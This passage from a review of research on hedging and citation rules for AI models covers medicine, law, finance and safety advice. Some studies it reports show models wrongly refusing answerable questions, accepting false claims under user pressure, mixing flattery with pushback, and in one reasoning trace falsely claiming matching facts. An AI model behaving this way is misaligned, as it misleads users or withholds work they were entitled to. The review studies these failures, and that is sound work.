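Boulanger's sample explanation also contains a well-made hedge: drugs to raise blood pressure may be needed if a reading below a stated limit is confirmed. The doctor can see what the advice depends on and measure it. One example doesn't show that the model usually writes this way, and Boulanger acknowledges that the explanations have had no clinical validation.

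### Fewer disclaimers, and warnings in the wrong places

Each of V3's explanations also ends with a fixed line saying that a physician must review it. General-purpose models have become less likely to add such a line themselves. AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* describes a study led by Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford, which found that medical disclaimers became significantly less common between 2022 and 2025 in AI models' answers to clinical questions and interpretations of medical images. Daneshjou and colleagues warn that without disclaimers, users may overestimate how reliable the answers are, and that even a very accurate model can't replace professional advice.

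A deployer who wants the disclaimer back can have software add it to every answer, which is more dependable than prompting the model to include it. But like any uniform hedge, the added disclaimer wouldn't help a doctor decide which answers to check.

A warning that appears only when there is danger would be much more useful, if it appeared in the right cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, on 60 patient scenarios. Researchers varied details such as the patient's race, gender and access to care to produce 960 conversations, then compared the product's advice with physicians' consensus. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. It handled clear emergencies such as strokes well, but in more complex cases it often reassured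 the user even after identifying dangerous symptoms.

The product's alerts about suicide risk appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm. A developer who only counted the alerts would have concluded that the product was careful. Finding the problem required comparing the alerts with the actual risk in each scenario.

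## Evidence from law, finance and safety advice

Law is a better field than medicine for testing citation rules because statutes and court opinions have fixed identifiers that a reader can look up. At least two experiments have tested a cautionary instruction on legal questions. Most other figures in law are error rates under a single prompt, so they don't show whether a rule would help. In finance, a software vendor has compared two prompts on a test with 15 finance questions. A mountain rescue in California illustrates the danger of unwarranted confidence in safety advice, but it was not a test of any prompt.

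### Permission to leave out the article number

Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, tested a one-sentence addition to a prompt on 118 civil-law questions from Taiwan's bar examination. The models chose one of four answers and explained their reasoning. The original prompt didn't ask for statutes, but the models usually cited them anyway. The added sentence allowed models to reason without naming an article number if they were unsure of it.

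| Model | Answers citing an article, before | After | Right answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 96.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.7% | 4.9% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.5% | 5.1% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.7% | 5.3% | 71.3% | 71.5% |

Most of the citations that disappeared were wrong. Liao had verified which article governs each question. Judging by the published shares, only about 11% of Gemma's answers cited the governing article before the change, compared with about 8% for Llama and GPT-4o-mini and 53% for Qwen. Qwen therefore kept far more of its citations than the other models did.

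The sentence also removed at least half of Gemma's correct citations. Without it, 11% of Gemma's answers cited the governing article, and with it, only 5% cited any article. Liao didn't report how many of the remaining citations were correct. Gemma's targeting score for citations would be about 0.49 if all of them were and about −0.09 if none were.

The answers hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini still got 62% of the questions wrong, though it now rarely cited an article number for a wrong answer.

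GPT-4o-mini cited articles in about 90% of its exam answers, but when Liao asked it directly about the content of the civil statutes, it expressed uncertainty about every one. This supports the view that models can express uncertainty they normally leave out, though expressing it about every statute is no more useful than any other uniform hedge.

A correct citation doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion either. On a further 120 questions about criminal law, 15–22% of answers, depending on the model, cited the governing article but were still wrong. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested whether models rely on the precedents named in a legal text by replacing a case's name with "Doe v. Roe" in 24 excerpts. The models changed their answers for at most 22% of the excerpts. They could often answer without the name because the rest of the excerpt stayed the same, but a case name in the text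 is still weak evidence that the model used that case.

### An instruction to stop

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, gave eight models an abstention rule that required no judgement about their own knowledge. The models had to argue both sides of a trade-secret dispute by comparing it with two earlier cases. The prompt described each case as a list of facts, such as an agreement not to disclose information. If the current case shared no relevant facts with the earlier ones, the models were told to write a set phrase and stop.

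In 30 sets of cases with nothing in common, GPT-4o stopped 26 times, Qwen's QwQ-32B 17 times and Llama 4 Maverick 15 times. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output stopped 7 times, and Llama 3 70B once. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Llama 4 Scout never stopped.

When the cases did have facts in common, GPT-4o used 85% of the available facts under the same kind of prompt, so it wasn't simply refusing to argue. In one written chain of reasoning, the DeepSeek model noted that it should stop if the cases had no common facts, but then falsely claimed that two facts appeared in both.

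Zhang and colleagues didn't run the test without the rule, so we can't tell how much the rule helped GPT-4o. The failures are still informative, because the models that failed only had to compare short lists in the prompt. A rule such as "If you can't find authority for a claim, say so" is more demanding, since it requires a model to know the limits of its memory. The researchers ran the test in May 2025, and current models may well do better.

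### When the right precedent is missing

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested models available in October 2026, mostly cheap ones, on 5,314 questions. Each question contained an excerpt from a US court opinion that cited an earlier case, and the model had to pick the earlier case's holding (what it decided) from five candidates. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Every question also included the option "none of these".

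| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a right holding was listed |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev is a decision model, a new kind of system that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The others are ordinary language models, which Demir ran with little or no reasoning. The prompt told them to identify the holding and didn't warn them that it might be missing or that a wrong citation would have serious consequences. The table shows what models do when they can abstain but no rule encourages it. Adding such a rule would be an easy and useful extension.

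Demir instead tested an outside check, in which software accepted Gemini's answer only when a second decision model, from Perplexity, chose the same option. The software sent all other questions to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but needless reviews, in which a person had to review a question even though the right holding was listed, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. If it is k times as bad, the two systems cost the same when

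18.4k + 3.0 = 9.4k + 12.7

which gives k ≈ 1.1. Demir knows of no measured value for k in legal research. But a needless review costs a lawyer one extra lookup, while a wrong citation can reach a court, so k is almost certainly well above 1.1.

### What retrieval leaves unsolved

Legal research products go further than a citation rule by searching a database of real law and linking their answers to what they find. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these products on more than 200 legal questions in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4 without such a product hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

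The hallucination rates are higher among complete answers, which exclude refusals, answers that missed the question and claims without a source. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%, so 21% of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Westlaw's product was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%, which gives a rate of 44%. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions and hallucinated on at least 17%, so more than two fifths of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

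In one case, Westlaw's product invented a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules stating that certain deadlines limit a court's power to hear a case. In another, Lexis+ AI relied on an abortion precedent that the Supreme Court had overruled. Search engines typically look for similar wording, so they can return passages that come from another state or predate a change in the law. For example, a search for the filing deadline after a car accident can just as easily return the wrong state's deadline, with a working link to the source.

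These products may have improved. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the study appears to have tested older versions. But newer general-purpose models had similar trouble in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which required citations in every prompt and checked whether the sources existed and supported the claims. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's share of failed claims fell from 86% to 29% on medical guidelines, but only from 45% to 33% on law. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning did slightly worse on law with search (36%) than without it (34%). Because every prompt contained the citation rule, these figures don't measure its effect, but they suggest that adding search to such a rule helps less in law than in medicine.

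### Who looks up the citation

Citations required by a system prompt are unusually easy to check in law. A US case citation gives the volume and page where the opinion begins, so a reader can quickly find out whether the opinion exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing this from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit. But the reader must check the case name as well as the volume and page. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at that page is Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.

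The same researchers asked eight models that had served as the free default in ChatGPT to draft legal documents from 92 prompts. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.2% for the best GPT-4o version from 2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including less well-known ones, which leaves more to check.

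Software can do part of this work. Given access to a legal database, GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors that researchers had planted in legal briefs or collected from older models. But only about 41% of its flags were correct, judging by its F1 score of 55%, which combines the two rates. It also caught only 53% of wrong page references. Checking whether a case supports a claim is harder still. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that frontier models accepted 40–63% of citations to authorities that discussed the right topic but made a different point.

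Hedging and citation rules don't help if nobody checks the output. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found invented quotations in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a course on using AI. A citation rule would not have helped this lawyer, who already knew the draft had contained false quotations and could have looked them up.

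Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore omits invented citations that nobody caught.

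The number of filings with invented material seems to have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. However, the recent figures may still rise as he adds older cases to the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, but by October 2026 his additions had brought the number of cases from before 2026 to 939, about a third more. A similar increase would bring the third quarter to almost 500.

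Checking that a cited authority exists would also miss many of these errors. Of 2,203 cases in October, Demir counts 933 in which someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. Charlotin's count can't show whether a prompt rule helps, because it doesn't include the models' instructions or the number of filings that used AI without a problem.

Courts have responded by making filers responsible for checking their citations. Florida now requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). This is harder on people without a lawyer, who account for most of the cases in the database and often can't afford to search a commercial legal database.

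### A vendor's test in finance

The software vendor JurisTech (2026) tested eight models on 45 multiple-choice questions. The first 15, on general knowledge, each included a correct option. The other 30, half on science and half on finance, had no correct option. The test used two prompts, one beginning "Answer questions:" and the other "Answer truthfully and honestly these multiple choice questions:". Other language models graded the responses without knowing which model had written them.

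With the truthful prompt, GPT-5.4 improved from "Fair" to "Very Good", Kimi K2.6 from "Fair" to "Good", and Claude Opus 4.7 from "Bad" to "Fair". GPT-5.5 fell from "Very Good" to "Good", and GLM 5.1 from "Bad" to "Poor". The other three didn't change.

This is weak evidence. Each model received one overall rating per prompt, so the effect on the finance questions alone is unknown. JurisTech describes a single run of the questions with each prompt, and a change of one grade could easily be chance. The phrase "truthfully and honestly" also doesn't specify what a model should do when information is missing. JurisTech recommends that banks explicitly tell models to refuse in such cases, but it didn't test that instruction.

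One of its sample questions shows why refusing may be the wrong goal. It asks for the return on equity of a food stall that "makes $3,200 a month", where the business received $15,000 and the owner's three brothers have a share. If the $3,200 is profit, the stall earns $38,400 a year on $15,000, a return of 256%. The owner's part of that depends on the brothers' shares. A useful answer would give the calculation, state the assumption about profit and ask how the brothers split the business. Grok 4.20 instead treated all the science and finance questions as unanswerable, without assessing them individually, and was still rated "Good".

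JurisTech's finance questions, like the tests with invented diseases, can't show whether a model is too cautious. To test for that, lenders should add questions that look incomplete but contain enough information to answer.

### A rescue on Mount Shasta

According to Financial Express, three hikers used Google's Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta in Northern California. The county sheriff said Gemini had advised them to take much less food and water than they needed. They planned to climb for eight hours but reached the summit at 7 p.m., tried to descend in the dark and spent the night in a canyon before rescuers reached them. It is unclear how much of this resulted from Gemini's advice, and neither the instructions it was given nor its exact words are public.

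The case still helps show what a rule should ask for. As with the filing deadline, a hedge such as "probably two litres of water" would leave the amount wrong. A rule to state assumptions, like OpenAI's self-check for high-risk answers, might help more. If the advice had been "Two litres is enough if you are back by mid-afternoon", a group running late would at least have known that its water might run out.

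A developer could also tell the model to err on the safe side: "When advising on supplies, allow for an unplanned night outdoors." Hikers who follow this advice will usually carry more than they need, but the extra weight is a much smaller problem than running out. The same approach works for some legal questions. A model that is unsure whether an accident victim has two years or three to sue could advise assuming two. Unlike a hedge, this makes the user safer even if they never check the answer, provided the true deadline isn't even shorter.

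### How the fields compare

The three fields differ in how easily a reader can check a claim and in what needless caution costs.

| Field | Easier to check | Harder to check | Cost of needless caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Whether a cited case or statute exists | Whether it supports the claim and still applies | An extra lookup for a lawyer, but possibly a missed deadline for someone without one |
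| Finance | Figures from a filing, and sums based on them | Forecasts, and whether an investment suits a person | A delayed loan or a missed opportunity |
| Safety | Limits printed on a label or in a manual | Weather, fitness and other conditions on the day | Extra equipment on a hike, but dangerous delay in an emergency |

The case for a citation rule is strongest in law, provided that a person or program opens the cited source. In finance, citing the page of a company's accounts would be similarly useful for a reported profit, and ordinary software can redo the arithmetic. But a source for a forecast shows only that someone else made the same prediction.

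Safety advice varies most in how well it suits a citation rule. A model can cite the label when it warns against mixing two cleaning products, but it has no such source for how much water a particular group needs on a particular day, so a citation rule could make a guess look more precise than it is. In an emergency, even a correct citation may delay urgent advice. Someone who smells gas needs to be told first to leave the building, and a rule that makes the model search, qualify its answer or ask three questions beforehand could do more harm than the overconfidence it prevents.

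## How well models keep to the rules under competing pressures

Most tests so far have used prompts that contained little besides the cautionary rule. In a real product, the system prompt also contains instructions about length and format, and the model has to follow the rule despite insistent users, bad references and long conversations. Researchers have rarely tested a cautionary rule together with one of these pressures. They have mostly measured how the pressure affects a model without such a rule, which shows what the rule would have to counteract.

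### Instructions to be brief

Developers often ask for short answers because they are faster and cheaper. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) used *Phare*, a benchmark in English, French and Spanish from the testing company Giskard, to test how this affects accuracy. For this test, they asked 17 models about satirical articles and ironic forum posts as if they were serious. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. No country does, but in the researchers' example of a bad answer, Italy will send Carabinieri under a confidential agreement called the "Colère" plan. A model passed if it rejected a made-up premise or, when the question was reasonable, didn't repeat the satirical answer as fact.

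Each model answered about half of the 876 questions under neutral instructions and the other half under instructions to answer briefly or "in a few words". Gemini 1.5 Pro's pass rate fell from 84% with neutral instructions to 64% when it was told to be brief, and GPT-4o's fell from 74% to 63%. The drop was statistically significant for 11 of the 17 models, including all three Claude models.

Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes the drop to the space a correction needs. A model can accept the false assumption in the question about elite units and answer in one word, "Italy". To correct the assumption, the model has to identify it, say that it is false and usually explain why.

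Lack of space can't fully explain this, because "No country has such a plan" also fits in a few words. An instruction to answer briefly may also imply that the question has an answer. A developer could address both problems with an exception: "Answer in one or two sentences, but if the question rests on a false assumption, say so first and take the space you need." Le Jeune and colleagues didn't test such an exception, but OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6 includes a similar one, which requires short answers to keep any material caveat.

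Giskard later tested newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were better than other models at debunking false claims that users stated directly, but no better at handling leading questions and subtle false premises. It gives no separate results for brief answers, so it is unclear whether brevity reduces GPT-5's accuracy as much as it reduced GPT-4o's.

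### Confident users and respected sources

Le Jeune and colleagues also tested whether a user's tone affects how often a model contradicts them. They presented false claims about topics like alternative medicine and conspiracy theories in three tones. An unsure user asked "Could it be true that...", a confident one mentioned that many people seemed to agree, and a very confident one wrote "I firmly believe that..." or cited an extremely smart teacher. A model passed if it rejected the claim or expressed uncertainty. Even by this lenient standard, confident wording lowered the pass rate by up to 15%, and the effect was significant for 10 of the 17 models.

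A model can be sensitive to one of these pressures and not the other. Brevity worsened the results of the three Claude models, but a confident tone made no significant difference. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern. Six models were sensitive to both pressures, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B were sensitive to neither.

Users often mention a false belief while asking for something else. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), an October study of seven models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares this situation with a direct request to check a claim. The researchers turned exam questions in five languages into false statements, then asked the models either to verify each statement or to recommend search terms or papers about it. The user was either a student or a professor.

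When the user only wanted recommendations, the models pushed back against the false statement in 65% of answers. Typically, fewer than half of those answers said outright that the statement was wrong. The others used only indirect wording, such as calling it "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". The models pushed back less against statements the user attributed to a textbook than against those attributed to a friend. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed pushback with praise or agreement in 60% of its answers, and most models tended to put the agreement first.

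Such indirect phrases would satisfy many hedging rules, but they are too weak when the model can recognise that the statement is false. The researchers had 300 people rate the statements before and after reading an answer. Among English speakers, 29% of ratings marked the false statement as inaccurate after an indirect answer, compared with 47% after an explicit one.

The researchers also tried beginning each answer with the words "Wait a minute". Models then pushed back more, some as much as when asked to verify the statement, but they also objected to some true statements. This technique isn't a system-prompt rule, because the developer has to write the opening words of the answer, which not every provider allows.

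A user can also demand certainty. In *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, a high-school student put 100 questions to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three forms, for 900 answers in total. One form invited caveats, one added nothing, and one demanded a straight answer with "no maybes, no qualifiers". GPT-4o-mini then rated the hedging in each answer from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive):

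| Type of question | Caveats invited | Nothing added | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Fact | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The demand removed most of the hedging, but "no qualifiers" is an explicit ban on hedges, so the result is better evidence of obedience than of the effect of tone. The factual questions were easy, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and the student didn't score accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether the missing hedges were needed. Each prompt ran only once, and a human rater gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini for 67 of 100 sampled answers. The system prompt also contained no hedging rule, so it remains unknown whether a model would follow one when a user writes "Just tell me how long I have to sue."

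### False citations in the input

Users and search results can also supply citations, some of them false. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces AuthorityBench, a benchmark for testing how a citation affects a model's treatment of a claim. The researchers paired true and false claims with real and invented citations, and also presented each claim without a citation. The claims covered general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Another model, whose prompt included the correct label for each claim, judged the replies.

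Invented citations did the most damage when the claim was true. These are the error rates on true claims for the four largest or most recent of the seven models:

| Model | No citation | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% |

When the claim was false, invented citations reduced the errors of Claude, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B but increased those of the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini. Claude and GPT-5.4 mini seem to have become more likely to reject any claim with an odd reference, so they made more errors when the claim was true.

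Some of this suspicion may have been reasonable. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, so a model might be given a fact about a film attributed to a medical journal. On legal claims, DeepSeek's error rate was 7% with legal citations and 36% with citations from other fields. Real citations also raised errors on true claims for six of the seven models, but "real" meant only that the publication existed. The results therefore don't show that citing a source that supports the claim makes a model less accurate.

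*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) used only false claims and found a much larger effect on an older model. GPT-4o-mini's error rate rose from 24% without a citation to 64% with a randomly chosen one and 61% with one that suited the topic. Newer OpenAI models may be less influenced by citations, but the two studies used different prompts and judges. Mao and colleagues' judge, GPT-4.1, was right 75% of the time on a separate test of spotting hallucinations.

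Neither study included a citation rule, but such a rule could be risky when the user has already supplied a false source. If the system prompt requires a source for every legal claim, the model can comply by repeating the false one. OpenAI's rule for GPT-5.4 forbids this by allowing only sources the model retrieved during the current task.

### Many instructions in one prompt

In Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, the pressure comes from the number of rules. They wrote 22 rules that software can check, including rules to give three citations, state a confidence score, stay under 50 words and reply in JSON, a format for structured data. They then combined up to 20 of these at random in requests for advice and measured the share of rules that each model followed:

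| Rules in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 96.4% | 95.9% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 84.5% | 82.3% |
| 16 | 62.1% | 25.9% | 53.5% |
| 20 | 60.4% | 20.0% | 43.3% |

No model could have scored 100% on the longest lists, because some rules are incompatible, such as a 50-word maximum and a 150-word minimum. But models also failed about 12% of the compatible pairs significantly more often than the failure rates for each rule alone would predict.

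JSON caused the most conflicts. In one answer, GPT-5-mini broke four other rules by using JSON, including one that required a section on its assumptions, and the output gave no sign that anything was missing. If a law firm's software needs JSON, a model could break the firm's rule about stating assumptions in the same way. The firm could add an "assumptions" field to the format to hold them. Anand and Chattaraj similarly found that models named sources more reliably when another rule required a section that could hold them.

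Researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reorganise the rules, merge overlapping ones and state which should take priority in a conflict. With 8 to 20 rules, this raised GPT-5-mini's compliance by 11 points and Gemini's by 3, but made no reliable difference to Claude's.

Models can fail to follow even simple rules that never conflict if there are too many of them. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to follow rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. It got 95% of the replacements right with about 37 rules, but could handle only 18 or 19 when it had to replace every word.

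*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) extends the range to 160 ordinary rules and varies their format and placement (system prompt or user message). Kutomanov reports in a review of earlier work that by 80 rules, almost no answer from any of the five models followed all of them, regardless of format or placement. Even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in only about 1.7% of its answers (0.95⁸⁰). A deployer needs to know how often models follow the hedging rule in particular, which this result doesn't show.

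How well a model follows a rule under competing pressures may depend on what the rule asks for. Kutomanov describes an experiment in which models had to follow rules about the form of their answers while working on a second task. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, but compliance with requirements for the end of an answer fell by up to 50%. Models may therefore follow a ban on giving doses from memory more reliably than an instruction to close with a disclaimer.

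Most of these rules apply to every answer and require no judgement about what the model knows. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), which tested up to ten rules at once, acknowledges that it left out if/then rules, such as "If you are unsure, say so." A model may remember that rule and still fail to notice that it is unsure, so tests of keyword and word-count rules probably overstate how well models follow hedging rules.

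### Long conversations

Models also follow rules less reliably as a conversation gets longer. Kutomanov's review includes SEQUOR, a 2026 test of rules about style, language and format over 50 turns. From the first turn to the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% when models had a single rule to follow and by more than 38% when they had several at once. In another test, users added requirements over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating them all at the end raised compliance by 22 points on average across three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so these models could evidently follow many of the rules they had dropped. A developer can do the same by having software repeat the hedging rule before each reply.

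Long conversations also give users more chances to get a model to accept a false claim. Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues tested this at the University of Arizona by repeating each of 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", up to 50 times in the same chat. According to Financial Express, GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but had accepted 18 by the end. In 34 of the 100 conversations, it switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the statement.

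When false statements were repeated, GPT-3.5, the weakest of the seven models, affirmed them 12.3% of the time, compared with about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Kelley reports in *Study*, the university's announcement, that all seven were more susceptible on obscure topics. A user who keeps insisting on the wrong deadline for an unusual claim may therefore be more likely to persuade a model than one who insists that a square has five sides.

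When the researchers showed the models their mistaken answers in new conversations, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of them. A developer could automatically send important answers to a new conversation for checking, where the user's repetitions can't influence the model.

The Rochester Institute of Technology's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a test there in which chatbots invented references to Hitler in films and added accurate historical details. The models could recognise a claim as false and still elaborate on it after a slight push from the user. One of the researchers writes in Stuff (2026) that Claude resisted this pressure best, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. Because the tests covered only films and novels, the ranking may not hold for medical or legal claims.

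### Testing for three kinds of failure

When a rule doesn't work, the model may have ignored it, followed it in form without serving its purpose, or applied it where it wasn't needed, and each failure requires a different test.

If a model abstains at the same rate whatever threshold the prompt sets, it is ignoring part of its instructions. To test for this, a developer should use questions that clearly trigger the rule. For example, if the rule is to ask where an accident happened before giving a deadline, the questions should leave out the state. The developer can run them with the rule alone, with the full system prompt, and after 20 or 50 turns of ordinary conversation. If compliance is 95% with the rule alone and 60% with the full prompt, removing the other instructions one at a time should show which one interferes.

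Software should check compliance where possible. Kutomanov reports that, with ten rules in the prompt, a language model acting as judge rated 66% of answers fully compliant, while a program that checked each rule put the figure at 21%.

When a model follows only the form of a rule, the failure is harder to detect because the answer passes a simple check. One example is a reference that falls within the required dates but doesn't exist. Anand and Chattaraj's software checks only the text of an answer, so an invented source could pass there too. Developers therefore need to measure how often the rule achieves its purpose as well as how often the model complies. If 95 of 100 answers cite a statute as required, but a lawyer finds that only 60 of the citations support the deadline, the compliance rate is 95% and the success rate is 60%. For a hedging rule, developers should compare the error rates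 of hedged and unhedged answers.

A test can detect needless caution only if it includes questions that need no caveats. In the LessWrong experiment, a model that had been invited to add caveats said that water boils at 100°C at sea level, then warned that the boiling point varies with atmospheric pressure. A legal test could pair each question that omits the state with one that names the state and concerns a common legal claim. It should also check whether the model rejects true statements supported by real citations. The developer should rerun these questions after each attempt to strengthen the rule, because a change such as repeating the rule before each reply may make every answer more cautious.

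To see how the pressures interact with the cautionary rule, the developer can write eight versions of each question, with and without each of three pressures: a request for brevity, a confident user and a false citation. Fifty questions make 400 prompts, which take 800 runs to test with and without the rule. If the rule prevents many confident errors in the plain versions but few in those that request brevity, the developer should change the instruction about length before rewriting the rule.

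## What hedges and citations do to readers' trust

Even a well-placed hedge is useless if readers ignore it, and a citation can do harm if readers take it as proof without opening the source. Experiments on readers show both problems, but also some conditions under which hedging and citation rules help.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024). Everyone could search the web. One group had no AI, and the other three saw Microsoft Copilot's answers, four right and four wrong, with links to sources. The first of these three groups saw no hedges. In the second, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and in the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but...".

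The table gives the estimated share of final answers that agreed with Copilot's. For the group without AI, this is how often people reached the same answer on their own.

| Group | Answer | Agreed when Copilot was right | Agreed when Copilot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | Unhedged | 89% | 67% |
| First-person hedges | Unhedged | 92% | 56% |
| First-person hedges | Hedged | 89% | 48% |
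| Impersonal hedges | Unhedged | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal hedges | Hedged | 83% | 52% |
| No AI | None | 78% | 35% |

Hedges made people rely less on Copilot's answers, especially the wrong ones. A first-person hedge lowered agreement by 8 points when Copilot was wrong and 3 points when it was right. An impersonal hedge lowered it by 15 points when Copilot was wrong and 12 when it was right. People who saw first-person hedges also seem to have become warier of wrong answers that had no hedge. Their overall accuracy was 73%, significantly above the 64% of the group without hedges. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy to only 68%, which could be due to chance. People without AI did best, at 74%, but the AI in this study was wrong half the time, which is unusually often.

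Kim and colleagues chose which answers to hedge at random, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong, and their benefit must have come from what readers did in response. Readers reported doing their own web search for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without one, and a search will usually confirm a right answer and expose a wrong one. Even randomly placed hedges can therefore help people who are able and willing to check. However, readers who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again.

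### When readers can't check

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested hedges on 210 people in the UK. Participants read recorded conversations in which someone told GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place, and then decided whether to accept its move. Only one group could see the board, so most participants had no way to check the move.

Participants who read GPT-4.1's original messages rated its moves 78% likely to be right on average, but only 36% were. The messages didn't convey GPT-4.1's own doubt. It was much less overconfident when asked for its confidence separately. Across a larger set of moves, it gave the pieces it had placed an average 55% chance of being right, and 53% were.

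| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on GPT-4.1's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

When researchers used the correct answers to place hedges on wrong moves, the hedges worked almost as well as seeing the board. No developer can do this in a real product. When the researchers used GPT-4.1's own uncertainty instead, 69% of the hedges fell on wrong moves, barely more than the 64% expected by chance. Hedging a right move cut its acceptance from 87% to 49%. Overall, participants who saw these hedges were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than with the description alone, and possibly worse.

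Ordinary hedges are probably more like this realistic version than the ideal one, since Sadi and colleagues found that unprompted hedges only weakly separated wrong answers from right ones.

The hedges in the medical experiment were no better placed than those in the other task, yet they improved readers' accuracy. The two tasks differ in many ways, but the most likely explanation is that readers in the medical experiment could look up the answer. Similarly, a hedge about a filing deadline may help someone who has time to find the statute, but someone who must decide immediately can only trust all of the model's hedged claims less.

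### Wording and display

The wording of a hedge can greatly change how often people rely on a model. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on the model 4% of the time when its answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little.

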